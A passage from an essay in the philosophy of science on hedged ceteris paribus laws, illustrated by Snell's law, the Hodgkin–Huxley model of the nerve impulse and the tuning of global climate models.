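Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, hoped that a more basic science could complete the list. Psychologists cannot explain in psychological terms why a stroke stops someone from acting on her wishes, but neurologists may be able to. A mental state such as thirst can take different physical forms in different brains. Fodor called a condition a "completer" if it and one of these physical forms together guarantee the behaviour but neither does alone. In the simplest version of his account, a hedged law is true if every physical form of the state has a completer.

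Stephen Schiffer objected that a state with so many physical forms is unlikely to have a completer for each. Fodor therefore allowed some forms to lack one, provided that they have completers in many other laws about the same state. This concession is too permissive because, as Peter Mott pointed out, it makes "other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt" true. Probably no form of thirst has a completer that leads to eating salt, but thirst meets Fodor's condition through the many good laws it appears in, such as the one about drinking.

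Fodor's defenders can block Mott's example by requiring that enough forms of thirst have completers in the law about salt itself. Woodward's example is harder to block. It concerns supposed laws of the form "other things being equal, charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared", where n can be any number. For every particle and every n, some electric field would produce exactly that acceleration. That field serves as the completer, so every one of these laws is true.

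Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey ask for less than a complete list. They compare a hedged law to a cheque, because whoever states the law promises to explain each exception by a factor for which there is evidence besides the exception itself, not just say that something must have interfered.

Astronomers have made this promise twice, with different results. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier attributed the discrepancy to an unknown planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of it. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein accounted for the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's explanations were reasonable when he offered them, and astronomers needed telescope observations to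 tell which was correct.

Independent evidence is therefore worth demanding, but this demand does not rule out bad laws. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) tests Pietroski and Rey's account on the claim that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball does not conduct because of its molecular structure, which a chemist can establish without passing any current through the ball. A defender of the law can explain every exception in this way, even though being round has nothing to do with conducting.

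Schurz proved that the difficulty is general. Pietroski and Rey's condition amounts to little more than the assumption that every outcome, whether or not it fits the law, has a deterministic cause that someone could identify independently. This assumption is too weak to connect shape with conduction, and it is also too strong because it leaves no room for chance. Schurz adds that accounts like these make it a law that a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo.

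Pietroski and Rey would excuse the failure of Snell's law in calcite, since X-rays reveal the crystal's structure without any experiment on refraction. That seems right. But someone who claims that head-on light always bends by 10°, other things being equal, could excuse the claim's failure in every pane of glass in the same way, by citing the glass's structure.

### Deciding what interferes before seeing the result

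Lange illustrates a worthless ceteris paribus clause with a runner who claims she can run a four-minute mile. Each time she fails, she mentions an exception she had not stated before, such as running on this track or on sunny Tuesdays in March. Her listeners soon realise that she will never admit to having claimed anything.

Lange argues that scientists' clauses differ from hers because training and practice in a discipline settle what counts as a disturbing factor. Researchers leave out factors too rare or too slight to matter for their purposes. An economist who claims that a larger supply lowers the price need not mention a comet that destroys all life on Earth. They also leave out what their discipline does not study. Crowded chicken farms, for example, are common and break the rule that ecologists use to relate an island's animal life to its area, but island ecologists are not trying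 to explain such farms.

Purposes alone would not stop the runner, who could declare that sunny Tuesdays don't interest her. Lange's 2002 paper, *Who's Afraid of Ceteris Paribus Laws?*, also requires that scientists be able to justify calling a factor disturbing without first finding out whether the law held in that case. They do so by comparing the factor with agreed examples. They need not agree immediately on whether the factor is disturbing, as long as the comparison can give a compelling reason for one answer.

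The runner fails this test because her only evidence that Tuesdays interfere is that she lost on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ceteris Paribus Laws* reproduces a remark by the economist Lionel Robbins that gives a case that passes. Robbins wrote that nobody in his senses would think an earthquake had invalidated the laws of mechanics by interrupting an experiment. We can tell that there was an earthquake without looking at the experiment's result, just as we can tell that a crystal is anisotropic before shining a light through it.

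Relying on a discipline's purposes is risky, though, when facing a new kind of input. Woodward notes that economists can ignore drugs that change how people choose because few people in a market take them. A firm whose customers were all taking such a drug could not ignore it. A clause that leaves out rare factors therefore carries over only to places where those factors are equally rare.

### Tendencies and what happens when the disturbance shrinks

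John Stuart Mill argued in 1836 that laws have no exceptions. A rising balloon does not break the law of falling bodies, because the real law is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall. The balloon has this tendency too, but the surrounding air overcomes it. A law that describes a tendency that is always present needs no ceteris paribus clause. Cartwright's account of capacities, described in the previous section, develops the same idea.

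Earman and Roberts ask how a tendency can explain what happened when something else may have outweighed it. Peter Lipton adds that we can't describe a tendency without stating the conditions under which it appears, which are the conditions the ceteris paribus clause was supposed to contain.

Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, answers both objections for physics. A molecule of carbon monoxide vibrates and rotates at the same time. Physicists work out how it would behave if it only vibrated and if it only rotated, then combine the results by a law of composition. Neither behaviour appears alone, but each contributes a definite amount to the measured energies. So a tendency can explain an outcome even when it does not prevail. In reply to Lipton, Hüttemann specifies that a tendency shows itself fully when the system is isolated from everything else, a condition he states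 without mentioning interference.

No real system is completely isolated, so he also has to explain how anyone could test such a law. He compares Newton's first law, that a body moves in a straight line at constant speed unless forces act on it, with an invented one, that every body rotates unless forces act on it. We will probably never see a body that no force affects, and a believer in either law can blame forces for every exception. But an experimenter can weaken the magnetic field around a charged particle. As the field weakens, the particle's motion gets closer to a straight line at constant speed and no closer to rotation.

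Hüttemann therefore adds a condition to Pietroski and Rey's. There must be evidence that the outcome would follow if the disturbing factor were absent, which requires knowing how much difference the factor makes. With this condition, Woodward's case of accelerating particles is no longer a counterexample. A particle's acceleration approaches zero as the fields around it shrink, so only the supposed law with n = 0 meets the condition.

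Snell's law also passes. Nobody can remove the anisotropy from a piece of calcite, but other materials have less of it. The two indices of quartz, for instance, are 1.544 and 1.553, and a quartz crystal bends one of the head-on rays by at most about 0.3°. As the difference between the two indices approaches zero, so does the bend. The crank who expects 10° can't explain this. The claim about spherical conductors fails for a similar reason, since a wooden ball doesn't conduct and a copper ball hammered into a cube still does.

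Hüttemann's test needs some rule for combining influences. He grants that strict laws of composition are probably missing outside fundamental physics, but he thinks local rules of thumb may be enough. We can add the forces on a car, but it is much less clear how to add the effects of several policies on an economy. Without a rule, we can't work out what would have happened if the policy we want to blame had not been adopted.

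### Normal conditions

Some philosophers read the clause as "normally". On Schurz's account, "birds can fly" means that birds normally can, which implies that most birds can. He offers this reading for biology, psychology and the social sciences. He argues that living things survive by keeping themselves in certain working states, and that they would have died out in the course of evolution if they were not in those states most of the time.

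Wolfgang Spohn takes normal conditions to be those that mostly hold in the small region of space and time where we live, and he thinks a law holds relative to what someone expects there. Hooke's law, which says that a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it, holds for carefully made springs handled with the usual care. Physicists could rely on it before they could list everything that might go wrong.

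If a hedged law is a claim about most cases, one failure does not refute it but a large share of failures does. The claim therefore has content that we can check by counting cases. But this reading does not suit every hedged claim. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, gives the example that sperm fertilise eggs, which is true although hardly any sperm do.

Counting past successes also doesn't help much with new kinds of input. Snell's law normally holds for windows, lenses and glasses of water, but it often fails for a mineralogist's crystals. Its record with ordinary objects is as poor a guide to those crystals as the boiler engineer's 3,000 successes were to what would happen at 140 °C.

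Rates do matter for another kind of exception, which Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, distinguishes from those that a clause can excuse. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system does not decrease, so an ice cube in hot water should melt. Yet a few possible molecular arrangements would make the ice grow and the water get hotter without any outside interference. Adding "except when the molecules are arranged so that entropy decreases" would leave the law with almost no content. Fenton-Glynn prefers to treat the second law as an approximation to a law about probabilities.

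His other example is an equation for the growth of an animal population. It gives the increase per year as r × n × (1 − n/K), where n is the number of animals, K is the number that the habitat can support and r is the growth rate without competition. If r is 0.5, K is 1,000 and n is 200, the population should grow by 80 animals a year. A cull would make this prediction fail through outside interference. But the population could also fall without a cull, flood or new predator, if the 200 animals happened to be scattered unfavourably enough. An ecologist can't explain away such a decline as interference, but she can estimate how often it should occur and check whether it occurs more often than that.

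### Picking out the mechanism before anyone understands it

Strevens argues that scientists who frame a causal hypothesis have a particular mechanism in mind, even if they have no idea how it works. On his account, the hypothesis "other things being equal, Fs are G" is true if being F causes being G through that mechanism whenever the conditions the mechanism needs are in place. Those conditions require that the mechanism can start, that nothing interferes with it and that nothing undoes its effect, but the scientists need not know what the conditions are.

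Suppose biologists who think ravens are black find a grey population and conclude that they were wrong. Decades later, someone discovers that an industrial pollutant had blocked the development of the birds' plumage. Strevens thinks the biologists would then decide that the grey ravens had never counted against their hypothesis, because it was about the natural colouring mechanism. He thinks astronomers have treated variable stars in roughly this way. Henrietta Leavitt found that the brightness of Cepheids, a type of star that brightens and fades regularly, depends on the length of the cycle. When a star that looked like a Cepheid didn't fit this relation and turned out to vary by a different mechanism, astronomers classed it as a new kind of star.

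For this to work, something must settle which mechanism the scientists mean. Leavitt's stars were all in one small galaxy, and her hypothesis concerned whatever made those stars vary. On Strevens's account, two stars share a mechanism if the same causal explanation applies to both. The method can fail, as it did when Victorian doctors asked whether hysteria causes insomnia. Their patients had many unrelated complaints, so the hypothesis had no shared mechanism to refer to, and Strevens counts it as defective rather than false.

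A hypothesis with a clause of this kind can still be false. "Other things being equal, ravens are black" would have been false if biologists had discovered that healthy ravens are naturally grey and that the black ones were ill. Strevens counts the Phillips curve as false even with the clause. Some mechanism does produce the curve as long as people's expectations of inflation stay constant, but economists meant it to describe the actual Western economies after the war, where expectations could easily change.

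Strevens's reading fits scientific practice well, but it can take a long time to find out whether a case counts against a law. Erasmus Bartholin described the double image in calcite in 1669, when nobody had a theory of anisotropic crystals. If Snell's law was about whatever bends light at the surface of glass or water, calcite never counted against it, because that mechanism requires an isotropic material. Bartholin could not have known this, so he could not have told a law with a hidden condition from a false one, or used the condition to predict which other crystals would double an image. A hypothesis may have the right hidden limits and still not help someone decide now whether a new case falls inside them.

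### Doing without hedged laws

Earman and Roberts conclude that nobody has satisfactorily explained what would make a hedged law true or how it escapes triviality. They also think that scientists don't need hedged laws. On their view, the laws of fundamental physics contain no ceteris paribus clauses. For example, planets' elliptical orbits follow from Newton's laws together with the assumption that only the Sun's pull matters. Hempel's proviso is part of that assumption, not of the laws. When a planet strays from its ellipse, astronomers know that either the laws or the assumption must be wrong, and they can look for another planet pulling on it.

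Woodward reaches a similar conclusion about biology and the social sciences, which may have no strict laws. With Christopher Hitchcock, he discusses an equation that makes a plant's height depend on the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation fails if someone gives the plant an enormous amount of either or sprays it with weedkiller. A botanist can report the range of changes under which the equation holds without deciding whether it is a law. A failure within that range would show that the equation is wrong, but a failure outside it would not, because she made no claim about those conditions.

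The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reutlinger and Unterhuber point out that the critics accept that science is full of generalisations with exceptions, and deny only that the phrase "ceteris paribus" helps us understand them. Roberts himself has since proposed a positive account, which treats hedged laws as vague statistical claims. The botanist loses nothing by dropping the phrase if she knows the range. But if she has tested only part of it, she has to decide what a failure outside that part means, which is the problem the clause was meant to handle.

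### When a failure counts against the explanation

Suppose the boiler device does not shut off the gas at 140 °C, and the engineer replies that something interfered. As it stands, her reply is no better than the runner's. For the failure to count against her claim, her clause must name a condition that someone can check without knowing whether the device worked, as Lange requires. The clause must also allow the device to fail even when the condition holds. Otherwise, no result could show that she was wrong.

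Her actual proviso was that heat affects the relay and the valve only through the thermometer. If she warms the valve on the bench and it sticks at 140 °C but works again when it cools, the proviso was false and she has a good excuse. This also meets Hüttemann's condition, since the failure disappears with the heat. If the valve and the relay both work at 140 °C and every part receives the right signal, she has no excuse, and her account of how the parts produce a shutdown is wrong. If exceptions arise by chance, she would have to state their expected rate instead, so that too many exceptions would count against her account.

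Her explanation may be true of boilers whose valves stay cool, but it does not show that this one is safe. Each new exclusion reduces the number of cases the explanation covers, which is Cartwright's original complaint. The owner needs to know before the water overheats whether the condition holds, so a clause that no one can apply until after a failure is useless to him.

An exclusion added after a failure is also post hoc in the ordinary scientific sense, so it needs new evidence. There is plenty of it for restricting Snell's law to isotropic materials. Physicists who add this restriction because of calcite should expect other anisotropic materials to split light too. Quartz does, and so does ordinary glass when squeezed hard enough to become slightly anisotropic. The runner could also test her exclusion by racing on several sunny Tuesdays and several sunny Wednesdays.

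## The Hodgkin–Huxley model and prediction from separately measured parts

Physicists restricted Snell's law because of calcite, then found evidence for the restriction in other materials. The British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley obtained independent evidence for a whole mechanism. They measured how parts of a nerve membrane behave when there is no impulse, then used those measurements to calculate what an impulse should look like.

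In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) studied the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre wide. An impulse, or action potential, is a brief change in voltage across the membrane that travels along the fibre.

### The membrane as a circuit

The inside of a resting axon is about 60 mV negative compared with the outside. In the model, the membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and ions cross it by three parallel routes. One carries sodium, one carries potassium, and a small "leak" carries chloride and other ions.

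The current through each route is its conductance, which measures how easily the ions pass, multiplied by a driving force. The driving force is the difference between the membrane voltage V and the voltage at which that kind of ion has no net flow. For sodium this is about +55 mV and for potassium about −72 mV, so opening the sodium route pushes V up and opening the potassium route pulls it down. The total current through a square centimetre of membrane is

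I = C dV/dt + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_L (V − V_L).

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. The constants g_Na, g_K and g_L are 120, 36 and 0.3 millisiemens per square centimetre (mS/cm²). The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the maximum sodium or potassium conductance is available.

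Each variable follows an equation of the same form. For n it is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where the rates α and β depend only on the voltage at that moment. One way to picture this is that potassium can cross the membrane only at sites where four particles are all in position. If n is the proportion of particles in position, all four are there at a proportion n⁴ of the sites. Sodium needs three activating particles in position, which gives m³, and no blocking particle in the way, which gives h. A fall in h is called inactivation.

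At rest n is about 0.32, so n⁴ is 0.01 and the potassium conductance is about 0.4 mS/cm². If the voltage stays 100 mV above rest, n rises to 0.96 and the conductance to about 31 mS/cm². The fourth power also delays the rise in conductance. If n rises from 0 towards 1 with a time constant of 1 ms, then after half a millisecond n is 0.39 but n⁴ is only 0.02. The conductance falls without this delay, because a site closes as soon as one particle leaves.

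These equations produce an impulse because m responds to voltage faster than h and n do. A small rise in voltage increases m and lets sodium in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls and shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops back.

### Measuring the conductances without an impulse

During an impulse, the voltage and the conductances change each other. A recording of the impulse alone doesn't separate the two effects. The voltage clamp separates them by supplying whatever current is needed to hold the membrane at a voltage the experimenter has chosen. This intervention stops the conductances from changing the voltage.

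The clamp also simplifies the equation. While V is constant, dV/dt is zero and no current charges the membrane, so the current the apparatus supplies equals the current the ions carry. No impulse can occur, because sodium entering the cell no longer raises the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley separated the sodium and potassium currents by comparing records from axons in ordinary sea water with records from axons in sea water containing choline in place of sodium. They then fitted the equations to each conductance. For one axon they analysed twelve voltage steps, from 6 to 109 mV above rest. They pooled the rates α and β from several axons and chose six simple formulas for how these rates vary with voltage. Together the formulas contain more than a dozen constants.

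### Calculating the impulse

Hodgkin and Huxley then let the voltage in the equations vary freely and calculated its course by hand, in steps of a fraction of a millisecond. The calculated impulse roughly matched the recorded ones in height, shape and duration. Its threshold was about 6 mV above rest, compared with about 8 mV in the experiments. The calculated peak conductance was between 31 and 53 mS/cm², depending on the conditions, and Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis had measured about 40 mS/cm² in 1939.

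The speed of the impulse along the fibre is a particularly clean test of the model. Besides the membrane equations, the calculation needs the fibre's radius (0.238 mm), the electrical resistance of its contents and the capacitance of its membrane, all of which Hodgkin and Huxley had measured on the same fibre. They could not solve for the speed directly, so they guessed a value and calculated the voltage forward from rest. The voltage grew without limit in one direction if the guess was too low and in the other if it was too high, and it returned to rest only at the right speed. Their first guess drew on a recorded impulse, but the starting value does not affect the final one. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, 11% below the measured 21.2.

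The equations also reproduced the stranger finding that an axon fires after an experimenter holds its voltage below the resting value for a while and then releases it. In the model this happens because the low voltage reduces n and raises h, so on release less potassium leaves and more sodium can enter.

The model got some details wrong. For example, the calculated peak was too sharp, and the model predicted that too much potassium would cross the membrane with each impulse, which Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain.

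This argument has the same structure as the boiler engineer's argument about 140 °C. An impulse is about 100 mV high and lasts a few milliseconds, and the clamp experiments had covered those voltages and times. The calculation therefore used each conductance only within the range where it had been measured separately, except that the voltage now changed continuously instead of in steps. Applying the step results to a continuously changing voltage required the assumption that α and β depend only on the present voltage.

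### Does it matter that they didn't fit the impulse?

Hodgkin and Huxley called the agreement satisfactory because their constants came entirely from clamp records, "without any adjustment" to fit the impulse. Philosophers distinguish predicting data in this sense from accommodating them, or building a model to fit them.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model illustrates the argument for giving prediction more weight. A modeller who started from the recorded impulse and adjusted more than a dozen constants to fit it could probably have matched its shape with equations that were badly wrong about sodium and potassium. But Hodgkin and Huxley first fixed the constants from the clamp data, so wrong equations could easily have given an impulse of the wrong speed or no impulse at all.

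John Maynard Keynes took the opposite view in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). He thought that how well data support a hypothesis depends on the data and the hypothesis, not on the order in which someone came across them. Suppose a second physiologist arrived at the same equations after studying impulses for a year. It would be odd if the data from the squid's axon supported her equations less than Hodgkin and Huxley's identical ones. Old evidence can also be strong. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit strongly supported Einstein's theory, although astronomers had known about it for decades before he explained it.

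The Mercury case shows that it doesn't matter whether the data came before the theory. But Einstein had no constant he could tune to fit the orbit, so the case doesn't remove the worry about models that were adjusted to fit their data. Such a model may match accidental features of the data, which statisticians call overfitting. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that successful predictions are valuable mainly as evidence that a model isn't overfitted. Someone who can inspect how the modeller worked has less need of that evidence.

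That seems the right way to read the 1952 result. Physiologists already knew what an impulse looked like, so the model did not predict it before it was observed. It matters more that Hodgkin and Huxley did not use the impulse to set the constants, and readers can check this in the published fits. Secretly tuning the constants would also have been hard. Hodgkin and Huxley noted that they usually could not tell in advance how changing one equation would alter the final solution, and the calculations were so laborious that they stopped two of them partway through the impulse.

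Keynes's side still has one good point. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the form of their equations as well as the constants, and they already knew that they wanted the equations to produce an impulse. No record of the curve fitting can rule out that this knowledge influenced their choices.

### What the success did not test

The calculation tested the conductances but hardly tested the particles. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was "no evidence" for the mechanism they had tentatively had in mind, because equations of very different form could no doubt have described the clamp data equally well and would probably have predicted the impulse just as well.

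Hodgkin and Huxley made the potassium conductance proportional to the fourth power of a variable, n. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay in the conductance better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the trouble. In *Axonal excitability revisited*, Clay (2005) replaced n⁴ with n⁶ and then with n²⁵ in an updated version of the model. He readjusted the rates each time to keep the fit to the steady conductances, and the impulse hardly changed.

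Other experiments do distinguish them. In 1960 Cole and John Moore held an axon well below its resting voltage before stepping it up, and the potassium current started later than n⁴ predicts. Fitting some of their records required powers as high as 25. Physiologists later measured the tiny current produced when charged parts of the channel itself move. Independent particles should all start moving at once, so this current should jump up and then decay, however many particles there are. In potassium channels it rises gradually, and Clay explains that this rules out n to any power as a description of the molecules.

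### How-possibly and how-actually

A how-possibly explanation describes parts and activities that could produce the behaviour, while a how-actually explanation describes the ones that do. Hodgkin and Huxley had first supposed that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule, a how-possibly explanation they later discarded. It gave about the right sodium current 0.2 ms after a voltage step. But the carriers would have to move inwards before releasing any sodium, which would first produce a large outward current, and the clamp records showed no outward current that large.

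In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), the philosopher Carl Craver uses Hodgkin and Huxley's published model to illustrate how a model can be useful without explaining. Some models only summarise data, some describe how a mechanism might possibly work, and some are sketches that cover gaps with "filler terms", which name a job without saying what does it. "Activation" might be an example of a filler term. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that the 1952 papers never mention ion channels. The papers are also not committed to any structure in the membrane. In *Why the Hodgkin and huxely model does not explain the action potential*, Craver argues that neuroscientists still lacked crucial details of the explanation after 1952, and that later discoveries about the mechanism supplied them.

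In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver replies to Marcel Weber, who held that the model's explanatory force comes from physics and chemistry. The model does use general laws, such as Ohm's law for the currents and the Nernst equation, which gives the voltage at which an ion's inward and outward flows balance. Many features of the impulse follow from these laws and the state of the axon. Craver concedes that this looks like an ideal case of explaining by deriving from laws, the view that Cartwright attacked with Snell's law, but he denies that the derivation is enough to explain the impulse.

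The equations support Craver on this point. Ohm's law gives the current once we know the conductance, but it doesn't explain why the sodium conductance rises and then falls. The model describes changes in conductance with the variables m, h and n, whose formulas Hodgkin and Huxley chose because they were simple and fitted the data. They saw little hope of calculating the time course from first principles.

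In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, Arnon Levy defends the model differently. He argues that it deliberately leaves out the molecules and explains the whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of many small events. A patch of membrane has many channels through which sodium can cross. Its conductance depends on how many are open, and someone who knows that number can work out the voltage without knowing what the channels are made of.

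Craver and Levy are partly answering different questions. One is why the voltage rises and falls. The relevant parts are the sodium and potassium conductances, which the clamp experiments had measured. At that level the model already gave a how-actually explanation in 1952, and an experimenter could use it to work out what blocking the sodium route would do. The other question is why the conductances follow the voltage, and here the model offers only particles that nobody had observed. Craver says that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves denied having an explanation, but their discussion separates what they had explained from what they had not much as Levy does. They do not claim to have explained the mechanism of the permeability changes, but they conclude that such changes are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated.

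The coarser level is also useful in practice. Jim Bogen (2008), in *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model*, attributes much of the equations' importance to their role in applying results from the squid to other neurons. The form of the equations can carry over more easily than the values of the constants. Hodgkin and Huxley noted that impulses in other tissues have such different shapes that at least some of the constants must be very different there. Those constants have to be measured again.

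### Inactivation that waits for activation

In the model, m and h each depend on voltage but not on each other. Bezanilla and Armstrong tested this in *Inactivation of the sodium channel. I. Sodium current experiments* (1977) using pronase, an enzyme that destroys inactivation but leaves activation working. They recorded the sodium current in squid axons before and after the treatment, and the difference between the two records showed that inactivation began several hundred microseconds later than the model predicts.

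The 1952 equation doesn't produce such a lag, because h falls fastest immediately after a large step in voltage. With a time constant of 1 ms, for example, 26% of the available sodium sites would be blocked after 0.3 ms. Experiments with pairs of voltage steps also showed the lag. When Bezanilla and Armstrong first held the axon at −140 mV, activation and inactivation were both delayed. They concluded that a channel has to open before it can inactivate. In a later model that Clay describes, channels can also inactivate from one of the closed states, but most open first.

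The 1952 model assumed that voltage controls inactivation in the same way whatever state activation is in. This unrestricted comparative claim needed an exclusive clause, roughly "provided that the channel has already opened". The ordinary clamp experiments could not easily reveal the need for this clause, because each voltage step set off activation and inactivation together.

Hodgkin and Huxley considered the possibility that the activating particles change chemically after they move, which would have tied inactivation to activation. They chose two separate variables because these were simpler to apply to the results.

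The mistake had little effect on the predictions. When Clay put a description of the sodium channel that links opening and inactivation into the model, he found that their order made no significant difference to whether the axon fired. So the model's correct predictions of the impulse's speed and shape were never good evidence that m and h are independent.

### One impulse instead of many

The second failure does affect the behaviour of the whole axon. Under a strong enough steady current, the model fires repeatedly. *Ion Channel Density Regulates Switches between Regular and Fast Spiking* reports that, with the 1952 values, repetitive firing starts at 52 impulses a second, or one every 19 ms. Clay (1998), in *Excitability of the squid giant axon revisited*, found that the real axon fires once and then stays silent for as long as the current lasts. The axon also responded only to the first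 of a train of 1 ms pulses about 10 ms apart. *Regulatory Evolution and Voltage-Gated Ion Channel Expression in Squid Axon* reports single firing in other squid species as well. One impulse is enough to contract the mantle and jet the squid away.

Hodgkin and Huxley had compared the model with the axon under steady current only for weak pulses that lasted 15 ms and moved the voltage by about a millivolt. They had also stated that their equations covered only short-term responses, but the long-term changes they described were of another kind, such as the gradual running down of an isolated axon. They had judged the model successful on records 20 to 25 ms long, and the false second impulse, where the model fails, arrives within that time. "Short-term" was too vague for a user in 1952 to know that the equations did not cover a strong current lasting 30 ms.

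The unstated condition, that the stimulus is brief or weak, was exclusive. It depended on a comparative condition, that the model's constants do not change. The model treats the voltage at which potassium flow balances as fixed, which requires the potassium concentration just outside the membrane to stay the same. But each impulse itself changes that concentration by releasing potassium into a narrow space around the axon. Clay estimates that the concentration there rises from 10 to about 16 millimoles per litre during a single impulse, which shifts the balance voltage by about 11 mV.

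That build-up can't be the full explanation, because Clay could make the model fire just once without including it. He also thinks that the 1952 value for the maximum sodium conductance is about double what it should be. With a revised potassium current, his model still fired repeatedly at the old sodium value of 120 mS/cm², but fired only once at 65. The model could reproduce a single impulse well despite an error of that size, but the error determined whether a second impulse followed.

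More than one change can repair the model. In *A simple modification of the Hodgkin and Huxley equations*, Clay, Paydarfar and Forger (2008) also removed the discrepancy. Ganguly and Clay explain in *Model of Type 3 firing in neurons (Clay et al 2008)* that changing one parameter of the potassium current is enough. In *Neuronal excitability and parameter variability in the Hodgkin-Huxley model*, simulations with varied parameters mostly produced a single impulse, so the 1952 values are one set among many that might describe a squid axon.

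As with Haavelmo's two cars, the firing pattern alone can't show which repair is correct. Somebody who changes a constant until the model fires once has made it fit a known result, and needs a separate measurement to support the new value. Clay took his sodium value from a clamp recording that another researcher had made in diluted sodium. The peak current was 0.75 milliamperes per square centimetre, which he calculates would be about 1.3 in full-strength sea water. The old constant gives nearly twice that. Because the recording was not made to explain why the axon fires once, it supports the lower value independently of the behaviour that value helps to explain.

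## Climate models whose parts are adjusted together

Hodgkin and Huxley measured the membrane's conductances separately and did not adjust them to improve the calculated impulse. Climate modellers can set only some of their models' constants from separate measurements. They choose others, including some of the most important, by running the whole model and checking whether it produces a realistic climate. They then use the model to predict a climate that nobody has observed.

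### What goes into a climate model

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes, often about 100 km across. Separate modules for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice exchange heat, water and momentum as the simulation runs. The atmosphere module uses the laws of fluid motion and thermodynamics to calculate how air and heat move between boxes. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, notes that climate scientists call this the "dynamical core" and more or less agree about it.

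Many clouds are much smaller than a box, so the core can't calculate them. Modellers instead use a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the combined effect of small processes from average conditions in the box. For example, a box with an average relative humidity of 85% may contain patches at 100%, where cloud forms. A simple formula might therefore start producing cloud when the average passes 80%. Nobody can look up the correct threshold, because it stands in for all the variation inside a box and changes with the size of the box. Lenhard reports that a cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen adjustable constants, most of them without a clear physical meaning.

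### Setting the clouds to balance the energy

About 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, averaged over the globe and the year. The Earth reflects about 100 of them and radiates nearly all the rest back to space as infrared. If a model reflects a few watts too many or too few, its climate drifts away from the real one even when nothing disturbs it.

Modellers correct this by tuning, adjusting uncertain constants until the model has the properties they want. RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, reports a survey in which almost every modelling group said it tuned the energy balance, usually by adjusting the clouds. *Reduction of systematic errors in climate models* (Hourdin, Rio and colleagues, 2017) explains why better cloud formulas don't remove the need for tuning. A realistic surface temperature requires radiation accurate to about 1 watt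 per square metre (W/m²), and the uncertainty in the simulated radiation is much larger. Modellers often develop a cloud scheme in a single column of air, checking it against a very detailed simulation, but they have to retune its constants when they put it into the full model.

An example with invented round numbers shows how tuning can hide an error. Suppose that real clouds cover 60% of the Earth and reflect 25% of the sunlight that falls on them. They reflect 340 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 51 W/m². A model's humidity formula produces clouds that cover only 50%. To match the total, the modellers raise the reflectivity to 30%, so the model's clouds also reflect 340 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 51 W/m². The energy balance is now right, but the cloud cover and the reflectivity are both wrong.

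The errors stop cancelling when the climate changes. If warming removes two percentage points of cloud cover, the real Earth absorbs an extra 340 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 1.7 W/m², but the model absorbs an extra 2.0 W/m². The energy balance determined only the product of cloud cover and reflectivity, much as the flat-road tests of Haavelmo's car determined only the ratio of engine force to drag.

Real models have the same ambiguity. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy built two alternative versions of a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton by changing uncertain cloud constants within plausible limits. All three versions produced nearly the same climate for 1981–2000, but their warming over the twentieth century was very different. The difference came from aerosols, the fine particles that pollution adds to the air. Aerosols cool the Earth partly by making clouds brighter, and the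 strength of this effect differed by as much as 1.2 W/m² between versions.

The ambiguity doesn't always matter this much. In *Tuning the climate of a global model*, Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues compared three plausible tunings of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's climate model and found that the choice of tuning affected the model's response to carbon dioxide less than they had expected. Such choices mattered much more in a later version of the model.

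### A model whose sensitivity doubled

A model's climate sensitivity is how much the global surface eventually warms after carbon dioxide doubles. In the Hamburg model it was about 3.5 K. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, report that it rose to about 7 K after programmers corrected several coding errors that affected energy conservation and cloud cover. The sensitivity rose because low tropical clouds now vanished quickly as the model warmed.

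The old model had already warmed more than the real Earth during the twentieth century, so a version with twice the sensitivity was bound to do worse. The modellers didn't want to put the coding errors back, so they decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 K by adjusting the model's clouds.

To measure sensitivity in the full model, modellers quadruple the carbon dioxide and simulate 150 years, after a preparatory run that takes weeks or months of real time. As a shortcut, the Hamburg team ran the atmosphere alone for ten simulated years, then again with the sea surface 4 K warmer, and compared how much energy escaped to space. Both runs could finish overnight. For one intermediate version of the model, the shortcut gave a sensitivity of nearly 5 K and the full model gave 4.8 K.

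The most effective constant controlled how strongly rising air in shallow clouds mixes with the surrounding air. With weak mixing, nearly all the model's low cloud lay in the bottom kilometre, which dries out as the climate warms. Stronger mixing put some cloud between 1 and 3 km, where warming adds moisture, so gains there roughly offset the losses below.

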